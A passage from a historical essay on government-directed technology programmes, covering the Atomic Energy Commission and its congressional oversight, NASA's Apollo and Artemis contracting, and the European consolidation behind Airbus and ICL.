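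Livermore's effect on the size of the arsenal is harder to establish. As a second laboratory, it gave the armed services more designs to ask for, which probably increased the variety of weapons and may have increased their number, but it was not the main cause of the buildup. The accusation that the lab spurred the arms race appears in the title of an article on the Philosophy of Science Portal, *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011). The American stockpile did grow from under a thousand warheads in 1952 to about 31,000 in the late 1960s, but the growth began with decisions made elsewhere. Before the Soviet test, a committee of senior officials had found production of bomb material inadequate and recommended speeding up the program. New reactors were nearly complete before Livermore opened, and under the 1946 act the president set the amount of material to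 be made each year.

The competition was also limited, because the University of California ran both laboratories and the commission paid for both. Livermore ended Los Alamos's monopoly on design, but the government kept its own monopoly.

### How oversight became sponsorship

The 1946 act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and all atomic legislation went through it. According to the Congressional Research Service, it was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could write legislation. It had about twenty staff on average, while most committees were limited to ten.

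Secrecy further increased the Joint Committee's power, since few other legislators could check its work. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were. He found out only after joining the Joint Committee in 1971.

The committee was fairly passive until the Soviet test in 1949, after which its members began urging a willing but cautious commission to expand. From 1951 the commission had to submit any proposed exchange of restricted data with another country and wait thirty days, which gave the committee a chance to block it. Congress later extended this requirement to other decisions, including some long-term electricity contracts. From 1954 the commission also needed the committee's authorization for new construction, and by 1963 it needed authorization for everything it did.

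The committee was now helping to make the decisions it was supposed to review. Its members fought Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman from 1953 to 1958, when he withheld information he considered confidential advice to the president. They approved his successor, John McCone, only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the commission. McCone then worked with them even against the president's budget policy. From 1957 the committee used its bills to start projects the administration opposed, and it refused to accept budget ceilings that would have ruled out programs it wanted. Craig Hosmer, a committee member, complained in 1960 that it was unclear which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission.

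Local interests played some part. In the mid-1950s the committee included senators from New Mexico, Washington and Tennessee, the states with Los Alamos, Hanford and Oak Ridge. But Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who studied the committee in 1961, found that geography seldom divided it, and they put more weight on its members' shared sense of mission. The members all wanted nuclear technology to succeed, and they often pushed harder for expansion than the agency they oversaw, which is an unusual kind of political capture.

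### The hearing against Oppenheimer

In November 1953 William Borden, who had recently left the Joint Committee's staff, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Much of his letter concerned policy. He accused Oppenheimer of delaying the hydrogen bomb and opposing efforts to produce more bomb material. Meade cites the historian Priscilla McMillan, who writes that Teller had gone to Borden as early as March 1950 to blame Oppenheimer for the slow progress.

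A security board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. Teller testified that he considered Oppenheimer loyal but would feel safer with public matters in other hands. The commission then revoked Oppenheimer's clearance, which ended his role as a government adviser. In 2022 the Department of Energy, which had inherited the commission's weapons work, vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

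In June 1954 the commission told Bradbury that neither it nor the board had attached importance to Oppenheimer's views in the hydrogen-bomb debate of 1949, and that Oppenheimer had been entitled to them. But the board's majority had called his conduct in the hydrogen-bomb program disturbing enough to raise doubts about his future government work. A scientist who read both statements could reasonably conclude that giving unwelcome advice was risky.

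The hearing did not silence everyone. A large number of Los Alamos employees sent the commission a statement about the case, and Bradbury held a press conference that September to defend his staff against suggestions of disloyalty. A junior physicist had more to lose by speaking out than Bradbury, who had the authority of a laboratory director. The government controlled the weapons laboratories and access to the information, so anyone who lost a clearance could not simply move to a competitor. The effect on dissent is impossible to measure because there is no record of the advice that people decided not to give.

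### Promoter and regulator

Congress opened the industry to private companies in August 1954. The new Atomic Energy Act let them own reactors if the commission licensed them, although the government kept ownership of the fuel for another decade. The act also provided for construction permits, public hearings and judicial review, which created a formal way to challenge a reactor (U.S. Congress, 1954). But the commission was also responsible for making nuclear power succeed, so each time it delayed a reactor for safety reasons, it slowed the industry it was trying to create.

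The Joint Committee had little reason to correct this, since its members wanted reactors built even faster. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, named after two of the committee's members, which limited what companies would have to pay after a nuclear accident. There was a reasonable argument for the law, since insurers could not cover the largest possible accident and companies would not build reactors without protection. But it also put part of the risk on the public, while the officials judging that risk were responsible for promoting the industry.

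### Civilian control and the breakup

There is a good case that civilian control did what its designers wanted. The commission needed the president's consent each year to make bombs. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the armed forces took custody of nearly all the weapons but still needed presidential authority to use them, as President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains. The act deserves only part of the credit, because it contained no rules about use. At least one group of elected members of Congress knew what the program was doing and could force officials to answer. Green and Rosenthal thought ordinary committees would have produced a smaller program and less advanced technology.

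Civilian control did much less to make the program answer to people who did not already support it. Congress usually received a single bill that the committee and the commission had already negotiated. Most members knew too little to propose an alternative, and secrecy made it hard for them to learn more.

Nuclear power stations changed that by bringing the industry into ordinary communities. By the early 1970s people worried about reactor safety and public health, and critics argued that the commission could not honestly regulate an industry while promoting it. The Joint Committee was divided too, with some members wanting it to cover all forms of energy. In 1973 the commission's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganized its staff without the committee's approval and faced no consequences. In October 1974 President Ford signed a law that abolished the commission and, after twenty years, separated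 regulation from promotion. Safety regulation went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while research and weapons work went to the Energy Research and Development Administration.

The Joint Committee lost its main ally when it was already losing control of civilian nuclear power to other committees. In 1976 Common Cause, a public-interest group, called the committee a "huckster" for the nuclear industry. Critics in both parties said it listened only to the nuclear lobby and had failed to deal with the spread of nuclear technology to other countries. House Democrats who wanted more attention to health, the environment and proliferation stripped the committee of its powers in January 1977, and Congress abolished it that August. Los Alamos and Livermore survived and still design American nuclear weapons.

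## Apollo and what became of NASA's contractors, 1958 to 2026

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. Congress responded by creating NASA as a civilian agency, which began work on October 1, 1958. Its core was the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a federal research body with three large laboratories and about 8,000 employees. NASA also took over the Navy's satellite team and the Army's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology still manages. In 1960 it added the Army rocket engineers under Wernher von Braun in Huntsville, Alabama. By the end of that year, the old NACA laboratories had 49 percent of NASA's employees and von Braun's center had 33 percent.

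Some of these teams had been rivals. The Navy's satellite project had beaten a proposal from von Braun's group, but its first attempt to launch a satellite failed on live television. NASA therefore merged competitors, but only ones the government already funded. The Air Force kept its own space programs, and the aerospace companies stayed independent.

Keith Glennan, NASA's first administrator, gave most of the work to those companies, partly because he disliked adding to the government payroll. His successor, James Webb, often said that 90 to 95 percent of Apollo's work took place outside government, according to Lambright's *Managing America to the Moon*. Boeing built the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket, North American Aviation built the second, and Douglas built the third. North American also built the spacecraft that carried the crew, and its Rocketdyne division made the rocket's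 main engines. Companies competed for these contracts, but the winner was then usually the only supplier of its part of the rocket.

### Checking the contractors' work

Many of NASA's engineers had spent their careers doing research, but now they wrote specifications, chose contractors and inspected the results. They could do this well only if they understood the work as thoroughly as the contractors did. *The Program Management Concept* describes how von Braun's engineers took apart every second stage that North American delivered, which nearly stopped production. Webb told them to trust American industry. At a meeting to settle the matter, one of the engineers held up a rag they had found inside the hardware. The two sides compromised on a "10 percent rule", which reserved a tenth of NASA's funding for keeping expertise in-house and checking the contractors.

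Webb also hired companies to help headquarters question both NASA's own centers and the manufacturers. General Electric had to check how the pieces fitted together, but *Chariots for Apollo* recounts that Boeing and Chrysler did not want General Electric's engineers making unannounced visits. Keeping the firms separate made outside checks possible, though each had reason to resist them.

Authority became more centralized after Brainerd Holmes, the head of human spaceflight, left in 1963. Holmes had gone to the press when Webb refused him extra money for Apollo. Under Holmes's successor, George Mueller, Air Force general Samuel Phillips ran a program office that controlled design, purchasing, testing and schedules for more than 500 contractors. Apollo now had something like General Groves's single command, but it had to work through companies that answered to their own shareholders.

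### Choosing a route to the Moon

When President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, NASA had not decided how to get there. NASA's *60 years ago* describes three options:

- In a direct flight, one enormous rocket would send a large spacecraft to the Moon, where all of it would land. This required a new booster, Nova, with nearly twice the thrust of the Saturn V.
- In Earth-orbit rendezvous, several smaller rockets would launch the pieces of a spacecraft, and astronauts would join them near Earth. The result would still be a very large vehicle to land.
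- In lunar-orbit rendezvous, the main spacecraft would stay in orbit around the Moon while two astronauts went down in a small lander. A single Saturn V could launch everything, but if the lander failed to rejoin the main ship, its crew would be stranded 240,000 miles from home.

Nobody had yet joined two spacecraft in any orbit, so most people at NASA thought the third plan reckless. John Houbolt, an engineer at Langley, one of the old NACA laboratories, spent 1961 trying to change their minds. According to *Enchanted Rendezvous*, a NASA history, none of the six voting members of one committee ranked his plan first. The chairman of the next committee would not let him discuss it, and told him to write his own report if he felt strongly.

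That November Houbolt bypassed his superiors and sent a nine-page letter to Robert Seamans, one of NASA's top three officials, asking "Do we want to go to the moon or not?" Seamans ordered a proper study of Houbolt's plan. Meanwhile, the spacecraft designers in Houston were finding that they could not give astronauts a good enough view to land a large ship. In June 1962 von Braun surprised his staff by endorsing lunar-orbit rendezvous. Many of them preferred the Earth-orbit plan, which would have needed advanced versions of their rockets and perhaps a space station. NASA announced the choice on July 11.

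Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought lunar orbit rendezvous was too risky. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, his staff looked for weaknesses in the plan before NASA could award the lander contract, because changing course afterward would have been almost impossible. Kennedy backed James Webb, NASA's administrator, and the technical decision stayed with the agency.

Robert Gilruth, who ran the Houston center, later said that NASA would have chosen the plan without Houbolt. Seamans and George Low, another senior manager, remembered it differently, and Low credited the letter with reviving the idea. If they are right, Houbolt's plan was nearly abandoned, as Philip Abelson's uranium process had been. Unlike Houbolt, who had only NASA, Abelson had the Navy's support. The company Chance Vought had also proposed lunar-orbit rendezvous early on, but could do little with it because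 NASA was the only customer for a Moon landing.

### Before and after the fire

By late 1965 North American was behind schedule on both the crew's spacecraft and the rocket's second stage. Its cost estimate for ten second stages had more than tripled, and deliveries had slipped by over a year. Phillips spent two weeks there with a review team, and told the company in the *Phillips Report* (1965) that it had too many people and could do the work better with fewer. NASA was paying for the extra staff because the contracts were cost-plus.

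Webb did not see the report until 1967. Lambright describes how its message grew milder as it passed from Phillips to Mueller to Seamans, and Mueller thought he had already dealt with the problem. NASA did not tell Congress about it either.

On January 27, 1967, a fire during a ground test killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee. The cabin contained pure oxygen at above normal air pressure and a lot of flammable material, and an electrical spark probably started the fire. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove and opened inward, so the rising pressure held it shut. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) found that nobody had classified the test as hazardous, and blamed overconfidence after years of safe tests with pure oxygen. Lambright reports, however, that an outside support contractor, which could only give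 advice, had warned Joseph Shea, the spacecraft's manager, about the danger of fire.

President Johnson let NASA investigate itself. Six of the review board's eight members came from the agency, but the board's report severely criticized both NASA and North American. Webb replaced Shea with Low, made North American replace its head of space work, and hired Boeing to oversee how North American's work fitted with everyone else's. NASA set up a flight safety office independent of the program's managers, and engineers rebuilt the cabin with a quick-opening hatch and far less flammable material.

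Two senators on the committee, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, thought North American may have felt NASA "had no alternative source" once it had awarded the contract. This concern applies to any program with one supplier per part. NASA kept North American. Phillips could threaten to take the work elsewhere, but a new contractor would have needed years to catch up, and Kennedy's deadline was the end of 1969.

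The first crewed flight slipped from February 1967 to October 1968, and the estimated cost of the program rose by $472 million, about 2 percent. NASA recovered some time by testing all the stages of the Saturn V together on the rocket's first flight, rather than adding them one by one, as von Braun's team would have done. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on July 20, 1969.

The Soviet lunar program is the closest thing to a control case for Apollo. Soviet design bureaus competed for the lunar mission, and after the program's leading engineer, Sergei Korolev, died in 1966, nobody could unite them. Their Moon rocket, the N-1, never flew successfully. This failure supports putting one authority in charge of a project with a single goal, though the Soviet program also started later and had less money than Apollo.

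### Cost, workforce and secrecy

Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* That conversion uses NASA's index of aerospace costs, which has risen faster than consumer prices, so adjusting for consumer prices would give a smaller figure. Including robotic Moon probes and the Gemini flights, on which astronauts practiced joining spacecraft, brings the total to $28 billion, or $338 billion in 2025 dollars.

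*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) reports that NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at 4.4 percent in 1966. In 1965, NASA had 34,300 employees and 376,700 people working for it under contract, more than three times the Manhattan Project's peak. The efficiency of the two programs is hard to compare because each made something new that had no market price.

Apollo offers very little evidence about guarding secrets. The United States wanted the world to watch, and about a fifth of the world's population reportedly saw the first landing. In 1963 Kennedy even suggested a joint Moon expedition with the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers who learned how Apollo would fly would also still have had to build a rocket able to do it.

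### What the spending did for the economy

Politicians often call for new "moonshots", assuming that Apollo's technology made the whole economy more productive. This is hard to test because NASA gave contracts to places that were already good at the relevant work and might have grown anyway.

The economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet program to list the technologies that spaceflight required, then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already specialized in them. Because the list was based on Soviet rather than American needs, NASA's choice of contractors did not affect the measure. Kantor and Whalley then compared the growth of these industries with that of other industries before and after the space race began, using data from 1947 to 1992.

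Employment and capital in the favored industries grew 35 to 50 percent more, but other industries in the same and neighboring counties gained almost nothing. Firms became larger but not noticeably more productive. Florida State University (2026), Kantor's employer, reports that each dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with the 60 to 80 cents typical of general government spending.

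The size of that multiplier is less certain than the lack of spillovers. The 2023 working paper put it at 1.6, roughly in line with other government spending, while *Moonshot*, the published version (Kantor and Whalley 2025), found "only modest" effects. Neither version detected technology spreading to nearby firms. However, the study covers only manufacturing in large urban counties, so it could easily miss gains in software or services. The working paper warns that it also leaves out spending at universities and NASA's own centers, and ideas that spread abroad or into other sectors.

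In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Whalley notes that the benefits of a general-purpose technology such as computers or AI can take decades to appear, but the effects of the space race had not grown much by the early 1990s. He thinks people should judge such a program by the value of its mission. That is a useful caution for anyone who proposes an Apollo-style program for AI on economic grounds, but it does not show whether a different arrangement of contractors would have produced more spillovers.

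### Support that did not last

Webb expected support for Apollo to fade, so he moved quickly. By the end of 1961 NASA had awarded many of the largest contracts and decided to build its new center for human spaceflight near Houston, in the home area of Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee that set NASA's budget. Lambright considers these decisions defensible on technical grounds but notes that they also won allies in many regions. Thomas helped Webb fight off cuts in 1963.

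Apollo's work was spread around the country, but that was not enough to keep the program alive. NASA's budget began to fall in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing, and in the 1970s it was worth about a third of its peak after inflation. The last crew left the Moon in December 1972. According to NASA's 1973 budget proposal, Apollo had met its objectives and further "funding is not required". The Vietnam War and domestic programs were competing for the money, and once the United States had won the race to the Moon, supporters had no equally clear reason to continue.

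The companies needed other work. North American's successor, Rockwell, won the contract to build the space shuttle, which President Nixon had approved in 1972 as a cheaper way to keep astronauts flying. By 1997 Boeing had bought McDonnell Douglas, the successor to Douglas, and Rockwell's space business. It then owned the businesses that had built all three stages of the Saturn V.

### A rocket written into law

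In 2010 the shuttle was about to retire, and President Obama proposed canceling Constellation, the program meant to replace it and return astronauts to the Moon. Senators from states with NASA centers objected. The NASA Authorization Act of 2010, which Obama signed that October, ordered the agency to build a heavy rocket, the Space Launch System, with the goal of having it ready by the end of 2016. It also required NASA to extend or modify existing contracts "to the extent practicable". Boeing got the contract for the main stage, the makers of the shuttle's engines and solid boosters supplied versions of the same products, and Lockheed Martin continued with Orion, the crew capsule.

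The law's supporters argued, reasonably, that canceling contracts costs money, that teams are hard to reassemble once they break up, and that the shuttle's engines had a long record of working. But the arrangement meant that NASA did not hold an open competition for the rocket, and its main contracts were cost-plus. This looks much more like political capture than anything in Apollo does, because Congress specified the product and, in effect, who would make it.

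In March 2022 NASA's inspector general, Paul Martin, told Congress that each of the first four Artemis launches would cost $4.1 billion, not counting development. The rocket accounted for $2.2 billion of that, and the capsule and ground systems for the rest. His office attributed the cost partly to cost-plus contracts awarded without competition and to the fact that almost everything except the capsule flies only once. The main engines, which the shuttle brought back for reuse, now fall into the ocean after each launch.

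The rocket first flew in November 2022, without a crew and almost six years after the date set in the law. That flight succeeded, and in April 2026 the rocket sent four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II, the first such trip since Apollo. Its planned upgrades went worse. In June 2026 NASA's inspector general reported that contracts for canceled Artemis hardware had reached $5.9 billion (Dinner, 2026, *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*). One item, an adapter connecting parts of the rocket, was on course to cost nearly half a billion dollars.

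NASA has also changed the next flight, Artemis III, from a landing to a test of docking with commercial landers. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) reports that the flight is on track for mid-2027. The agency hopes to land in 2028 and will wait for test results before choosing between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

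Contractors and Congress may not deserve all the blame for the delays, because Artemis has had less money than Apollo. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) estimates that Artemis will have spent about $105 billion by its first landing, compared with $290 billion for Apollo in 2025 dollars. Apollo also got its money early, when engineers had the most problems to solve. Still, slow funding does not explain why NASA kept buying such an expensive rocket after private companies began offering large ones.

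### Two companies at a fixed price

NASA bought its next crew capsules differently, paying two companies fixed prices. In September 2014, its Commercial Crew program gave Boeing a contract worth up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX one worth up to $2.6 billion to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Each company designed and owned its vehicle, while NASA set the safety requirements and paid as the companies reached milestones. Around the same time, the Pentagon relied heavily on United Launch Alliance, which had combined Boeing's and Lockheed Martin's rocket businesses.

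SpaceX flew its first astronauts in May 2020, about three years later than planned, and began regular service that November. NASA later ordered eight more missions beyond the original six. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, failed to reach the space station on its first uncrewed test in 2019 and succeeded in 2022. When it carried two astronauts in June 2024, thrusters failed and helium leaked. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March. In November 2025 NASA cut its firm order from six Starliner missions to four and decided that the next would carry only cargo.

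Boeing has recorded more than $2 billion in losses on its fixed-price Starliner contract, most of which NASA would probably have paid under a cost-plus contract. But in 2019 the inspector general found that NASA had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million above the fixed price, partly to keep it in the program. A buyer that badly wants a second supplier gives that supplier some bargaining power, even under a fixed-price contract.

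The second supplier proved worth having, though not in the way many people expected. Boeing had far more experience than SpaceX, and NASA's evaluators had rated its proposal higher. If NASA had chosen only one company in 2014, it might well have picked Boeing, and American astronauts would have depended on Russian capsules for several more years. Capsules for short trips to orbit are easier to build than a Moon rocket, so the price difference between Commercial Crew and the Space Launch System overstates what competition alone could save.

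## Airbus and ICL: European governments combine rival firms

NASA got a second crew capsule by paying two American companies to compete, but European governments in the 1960s had no company that looked big enough to catch up with the American firms that dominated airliners and computers. The governments thought they could not do without either industry, so they combined firms in both. Airbus, which joined French, German, British and Spanish aircraft makers, eventually overtook Boeing. International Computers Limited (ICL), which joined Britain's computer makers in 1968, needed a government rescue in 1981 and later became part of Fujitsu, a Japanese competitor.

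### How the Airbus partnership worked

European companies built good airliners after the war but sold few. France's Caravelle and Britain's Trident and One-Eleven each sold fewer than 300, while Boeing sold over 1,800 of its 727. Designing an airliner costs about the same however many the company sells, and workers get faster with each one they build, so each plane in a small production run is very expensive to make. Irwin and Pavcnik (2001) call these economies of scale "enormous relative to market demand" in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*.

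The French, British and West German governments set up a working group on a large airliner in 1965 and in 1967 agreed to pay its entire development cost, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off*. Britain withdrew in April 1969, although the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed on as a supplier of wings. France and West Germany founded Airbus Industrie in December 1970. Spain soon joined, and Britain came back in 1979. From then on the French and German partners held 37.9 percent each, British Aerospace 20 percent and Spain's CASA 4.2 percent.

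Airbus Industrie was a partnership under French law, and its members kept their own factories, employees and accounts. The French made the cockpit, the British the wings, the Germans much of the fuselage and the Spanish the horizontal tail. A small central organization in Toulouse sold the aircraft and coordinated the design. No single legal entity produced Airbus airliners before 2001 (Lester 2011, *The WTO EC*).

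This arrangement gave each partner a reason to overcharge, because each partner both owned part of Airbus Industrie and supplied it. A partner with a 20 percent share that charged $10 million too much for its parts would collect all $10 million and bear only $2 million of the cost. The partners did not have to show each other their actual costs, so nobody could say exactly how much an Airbus cost to build.

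Governments financed the development of new aircraft through launch aid, with each government lending money to its own national company. The company repaid the loan, at a below-market interest rate, through a royalty on every aircraft sold. If the aircraft failed, the company did not have to repay the balance. Launch aid therefore moved much of the risk to taxpayers, as a cost-plus contract does. But unlike a cost-plus contractor, which earns its fee from the government, Airbus could earn money only by selling aircraft to airlines.

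Estimates of the total support differ because they measure different things. Klepper (1994), in *Industrial Policy in the Transport Aircraft Industry*, put government payments since 1970 at $11 billion to $12 billion or more and noted American estimates as high as $20 billion. American Compass (2023), a US think tank, counts more than $22 billion in launch aid by 2018. These totals overstate the subsidy on models that sold well, because the companies repaid much of the money, and the subsidy in a repaid loan is the interest the government could have charged but didn't.

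### Unsold A300s and a new kind of cockpit

The first Airbus, the A300, entered service with Air France in May 1974. It was the first wide-body airliner with two engines, which made it cheaper to run than American designs with three. Airlines still hesitated to buy from a newcomer. From late 1975 Airbus went well over a year without an order, and finished aircraft stood in Toulouse without buyers. In 1977 it lent four A300s to Eastern Air Lines, an American carrier, for a six-month trial, and Eastern then ordered 23. Eastern's order was a better test of the aircraft's commercial appeal than Air France's, because Eastern had no obligation to any European government.

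Even so, Airbus had sold only 481 A300s by 1998, while Boeing had sold about 1,185 of its 747s, according to Irwin and Pavcnik. American Compass reports that Airbus did not make an operating profit until 1990, twenty years after its founding. Private investors would probably have stopped funding it long before then.

Patient government support was not enough to make an aircraft succeed, though. West Germany also supported a short-haul jet, the VFW 614, but it found few customers and the programme collapsed when the aid ended in 1977. Works in Progress argues that the biggest reason for Airbus's success was its attention to customers. Airbus's engineers shrank the A300 before building it because airlines thought the original design was too big. They also adopted English as their working language because most airlines already used it with American suppliers.

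The A320, a smaller aircraft that entered service in 1988, made Airbus a full competitor. It was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls. The pilot's stick sends electronic signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail and stop the pilot from pushing the aircraft beyond safe limits. Older aircraft connect the pilot's controls to these surfaces with cables and hydraulics. Airbus put similar cockpits in its later models, so pilots could move between them with little retraining. Boeing, which had thousands of older 737s in service and good reason to keep new ones familiar to their pilots, did not sell a fly-by-wire airliner until 1995. By October 2026 Airbus had built almost 13,000 aircraft of the A320 family, more than any other airliner.

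### One company and the A380's wiring

The partnership became harder to manage as Airbus grew. In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners put their Airbus factories and engineers into a new company, EADS, in return for shares. In 2001 EADS and Britain's BAE Systems combined all their Airbus operations in one company, Airbus SAS, and in 2006 EADS bought BAE's 20 percent. Airbus now had one set of accounts, but it still divided work and senior jobs by nationality. EADS had two chief executives, one French and one German.

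Its most ambitious project was the A380, a double-deck airliner that could carry more than 500 people. Engineers in Hamburg designed the wiring for the fuselage sections built there, and workers in Toulouse joined the sections together. The German and Spanish sites used version 4 of the design program CATIA, while the French and British sites had moved to version 5. Version 5 was a rewrite of version 4, and designs did not transfer cleanly between them. When engineers at one site changed part of the structure, the wiring drawings at another site did not always change to match.

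Each A380 contained about 530 kilometers of wire. When the first sections reached Toulouse, workers found that many wire bundles were too short to reach their connectors. Teams of electricians came from Hamburg to pull out wiring and refit it by hand. Because every airline wanted a different cabin, a repair on one aircraft did not necessarily work on the next.

Airbus announced delays to the A380 in June 2005, June 2006 and October 2006, which together put the program about two years behind schedule. EADS shares fell 26 percent in one day after the second announcement. By October 2006, the company expected the delays to reduce its profits by €4.8 billion through 2010. Airbus delivered the first A380 to Singapore Airlines in October 2007 and delivered no others that year.

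Political work-sharing may be only partly to blame for this. Airbus had divided earlier models between the same countries without such a disaster, and a company with no government shareholders can also let two offices use incompatible software. Boeing's 787, which relied on suppliers around the world, was more than three years late. But work-sharing made the A380's problem harder to fix. Christian Streiff, whom EADS appointed to run Airbus in July 2006, resigned after about three months, complaining that he lacked the authority to carry out his recovery plan. When Airbus cut 10,000 jobs the next year, French and German politicians argued about how many each country should lose.

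Airbus delivered 251 A380s before production ended in 2021, far fewer than it had hoped. Governments got their money back only as aircraft sold, so taxpayers bore part of the loss.

### Who gained from Airbus?

Economists have tried to work out what the airliner market would have looked like without Airbus. Neven and Seabright (1995), in *European Industrial Policy*, built a model of the industry and calibrated it by choosing parameters that made it match the real one. An economist can remove Airbus from such a model and recalculate prices and profits. Irwin and Pavcnik explain that these studies look at the costs and profits of Airbus's rivals and at consumer surplus, the value airlines get from an aircraft beyond what they pay for it.

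Airbus clearly took sales from American manufacturers, but how much airlines gained is less clear. An extra competitor pushes prices down, but it also leaves each manufacturer with fewer aircraft over which to spread its costs. The gain also depends on what would have happened to the weaker American firms without Airbus. Lockheed left the airliner business in the 1980s, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Airbus partly replaced a competitor if McDonnell Douglas would otherwise have thrived, but it prevented a Boeing monopoly if McDonnell Douglas would have failed anyway.

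Irwin and Pavcnik instead used actual prices, sales and features of wide-body aircraft from 1969 to 1998 to estimate how airlines choose between models. A 1 percent price increase reduced a model's market share by about 2.9 percent in the early 1970s and by 7.8 percent in the late 1990s. Airlines had become much more willing to switch models, even though two American manufacturers had left the market. Irwin and Pavcnik suggest this was because each firm offered more models and more used aircraft were available.

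They also studied a 1992 agreement in which the United States and Europe limited launch aid to a third of an aircraft model's development cost. Aircraft prices then rose by about 3.7 percent, which in their economic model of the wide-body market corresponds to a 5 percent increase in the cost of building each aircraft. This suggests that some of the earlier subsidy had reached airlines everywhere, including American ones, through lower prices. But the early 1990s were also turbulent for airlines, so it is hard to be sure that the agreement caused the whole increase.

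The paper also predicted, years before the A380 flew, that the plane would take up to 14.8 percentage points of the long-range market from the Boeing 747 and even more from Airbus's own large aircraft. It does not estimate whether Airbus was worth its total cost to the public. It also gives a reason for caution about competition itself, citing a simulation by the economist Lanier Benkard in which limiting any one firm's market share harmed airlines.

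Having two manufacturers also made supply somewhat more secure. Regulators grounded Boeing's 737 Max in March 2019 after two crashes, and it stayed out of service for twenty months. Airlines that flew the A320 could keep flying it, but Airbus had sold its production years ahead and could not quickly replace the missing Boeings.

### The subsidy dispute and the bribery settlement

The United States filed a complaint about Airbus at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in October 2004, and Europe soon filed one about Boeing. In 2010 a WTO panel found that European governments had provided about $15 billion in launch aid, covering every model Airbus had made, according to *Fighting Unfair Trade Practices, Winning at the WTO*, a summary by the US trade representative's office. The panel also ruled that some of the A380 aid was an export subsidy, which WTO rules ban outright. An appeal in 2011 overturned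 the reasoning behind that ruling but upheld the main finding, that the subsidies had cost Boeing sales. Lester points out that the rulings applied to the terms of particular loans and did not make launch aid itself illegal, so the two sides could go on arguing about what terms would be acceptable.

Boeing had received public money too. In the parallel case, a panel found at least $5.3 billion in American subsidies between 1989 and 2006, much of it through research paid for by NASA and the Pentagon, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *World Trade Organization announces decision in DS 353 dispute* reports. The United States imposed tariffs on European goods in October 2019, and the EU followed with tariffs on American goods in November 2020. Some of the tariffs fell on products unrelated to aircraft, such as wheat, so farmers and importers paid for a dispute between two manufacturers. In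 June 2021 the two sides suspended the tariffs for five years.

That truce was due to expire in July 2026. The EU extended its side, and the United States had not reinstated its tariffs, according to *EU-US Boeing Airbus dispute*, a Gafta notice for grain traders. On July 9, President Trump also ordered 180 days of talks over imported aircraft instead of imposing new tariffs, according to *US Government imposes 180 day pause on aircraft import tariffs* (Corry, 2026). That period ends in early January 2027.

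By then a new dispute had started over a €3 billion research and development loan to Airbus, which the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, had announced on June 29. Boeing asked Washington to demand the loan's terms, and the bank replied that it was "a normal loan, carrying interest", according to Reuters' *Boeing asks US to intervene over record EU loan to Airbus*. In late October the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said he still had no details and warned that the loan might break the truce. *The U.S. and EU could break their tariff truce* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes how this could also endanger the wider trade deal between the two sides. The EU rejected Greer's complaint. The bank's earlier loans to Airbus were the only kind of support that the 2010 panel did not find to be subsidies specific to Airbus, and WTO rules restrict only specific subsidies. That helps Europe's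 case but doesn't settle the status of the new loan.

Airbus therefore still has political backing more than fifty years after its founding, and the French, German and Spanish governments together own about a quarter of it. Public ownership did not prevent corruption. In January 2020 Airbus agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to France, Britain and the United States to settle investigations into bribery and breaches of American arms-export rules. It had used intermediaries to bribe officials and airline executives in several countries. Some of its sales are thus poor evidence of what customers wanted, though bribery can hardly explain thousands of orders over several decades. Prosecutors in France and Britain pursued a company their own governments had helped to create, which suggests that political capture had limits.

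### Britain merges its computer makers

In April 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Customers who outgrew one machine could buy a larger one without rewriting their programs. IBM spent about $5 billion on the project, far more than any British company could raise.

Harold Wilson's Labour government came to power that October and created a Ministry of Technology, with the computer industry as an early priority. Ministers believed British firms were too small and scattered to compete with American ones, and in 1966 they set up a public body, the Industrial Reorganisation Corporation, to promote mergers. Computer makers had already been merging for years. By 1967 two large groups remained, International Computers and Tabulators (ICT) and English Electric, which had just taken over a third maker, Elliott Automation.

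The government pressed them to merge, and ICL began operating in July 1968. The government paid £3.5 million for 10.5 percent of the shares and gave £13.5 million for research. The total, about $41 million, was less than 1 percent of what IBM had spent on the System/360. Edward Heath's Conservative government added £40 million in 1972 and 1973, and government departments favored ICL when they bought large computers.

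ICL's two main product lines were incompatible. ICT's 1900 series, which came from a design by a Canadian subsidiary of the British firm Ferranti, handled data in units of 24 bits. English Electric's System 4 followed IBM's design, with units of 8 and 32 bits. Programs written for one would not run on the other, and thousands of customers had already paid for theirs. ICL chose to design a third line, the 2900 series, and keep the old ones going in the meantime, rather than drop one and anger its users or pay to develop both.

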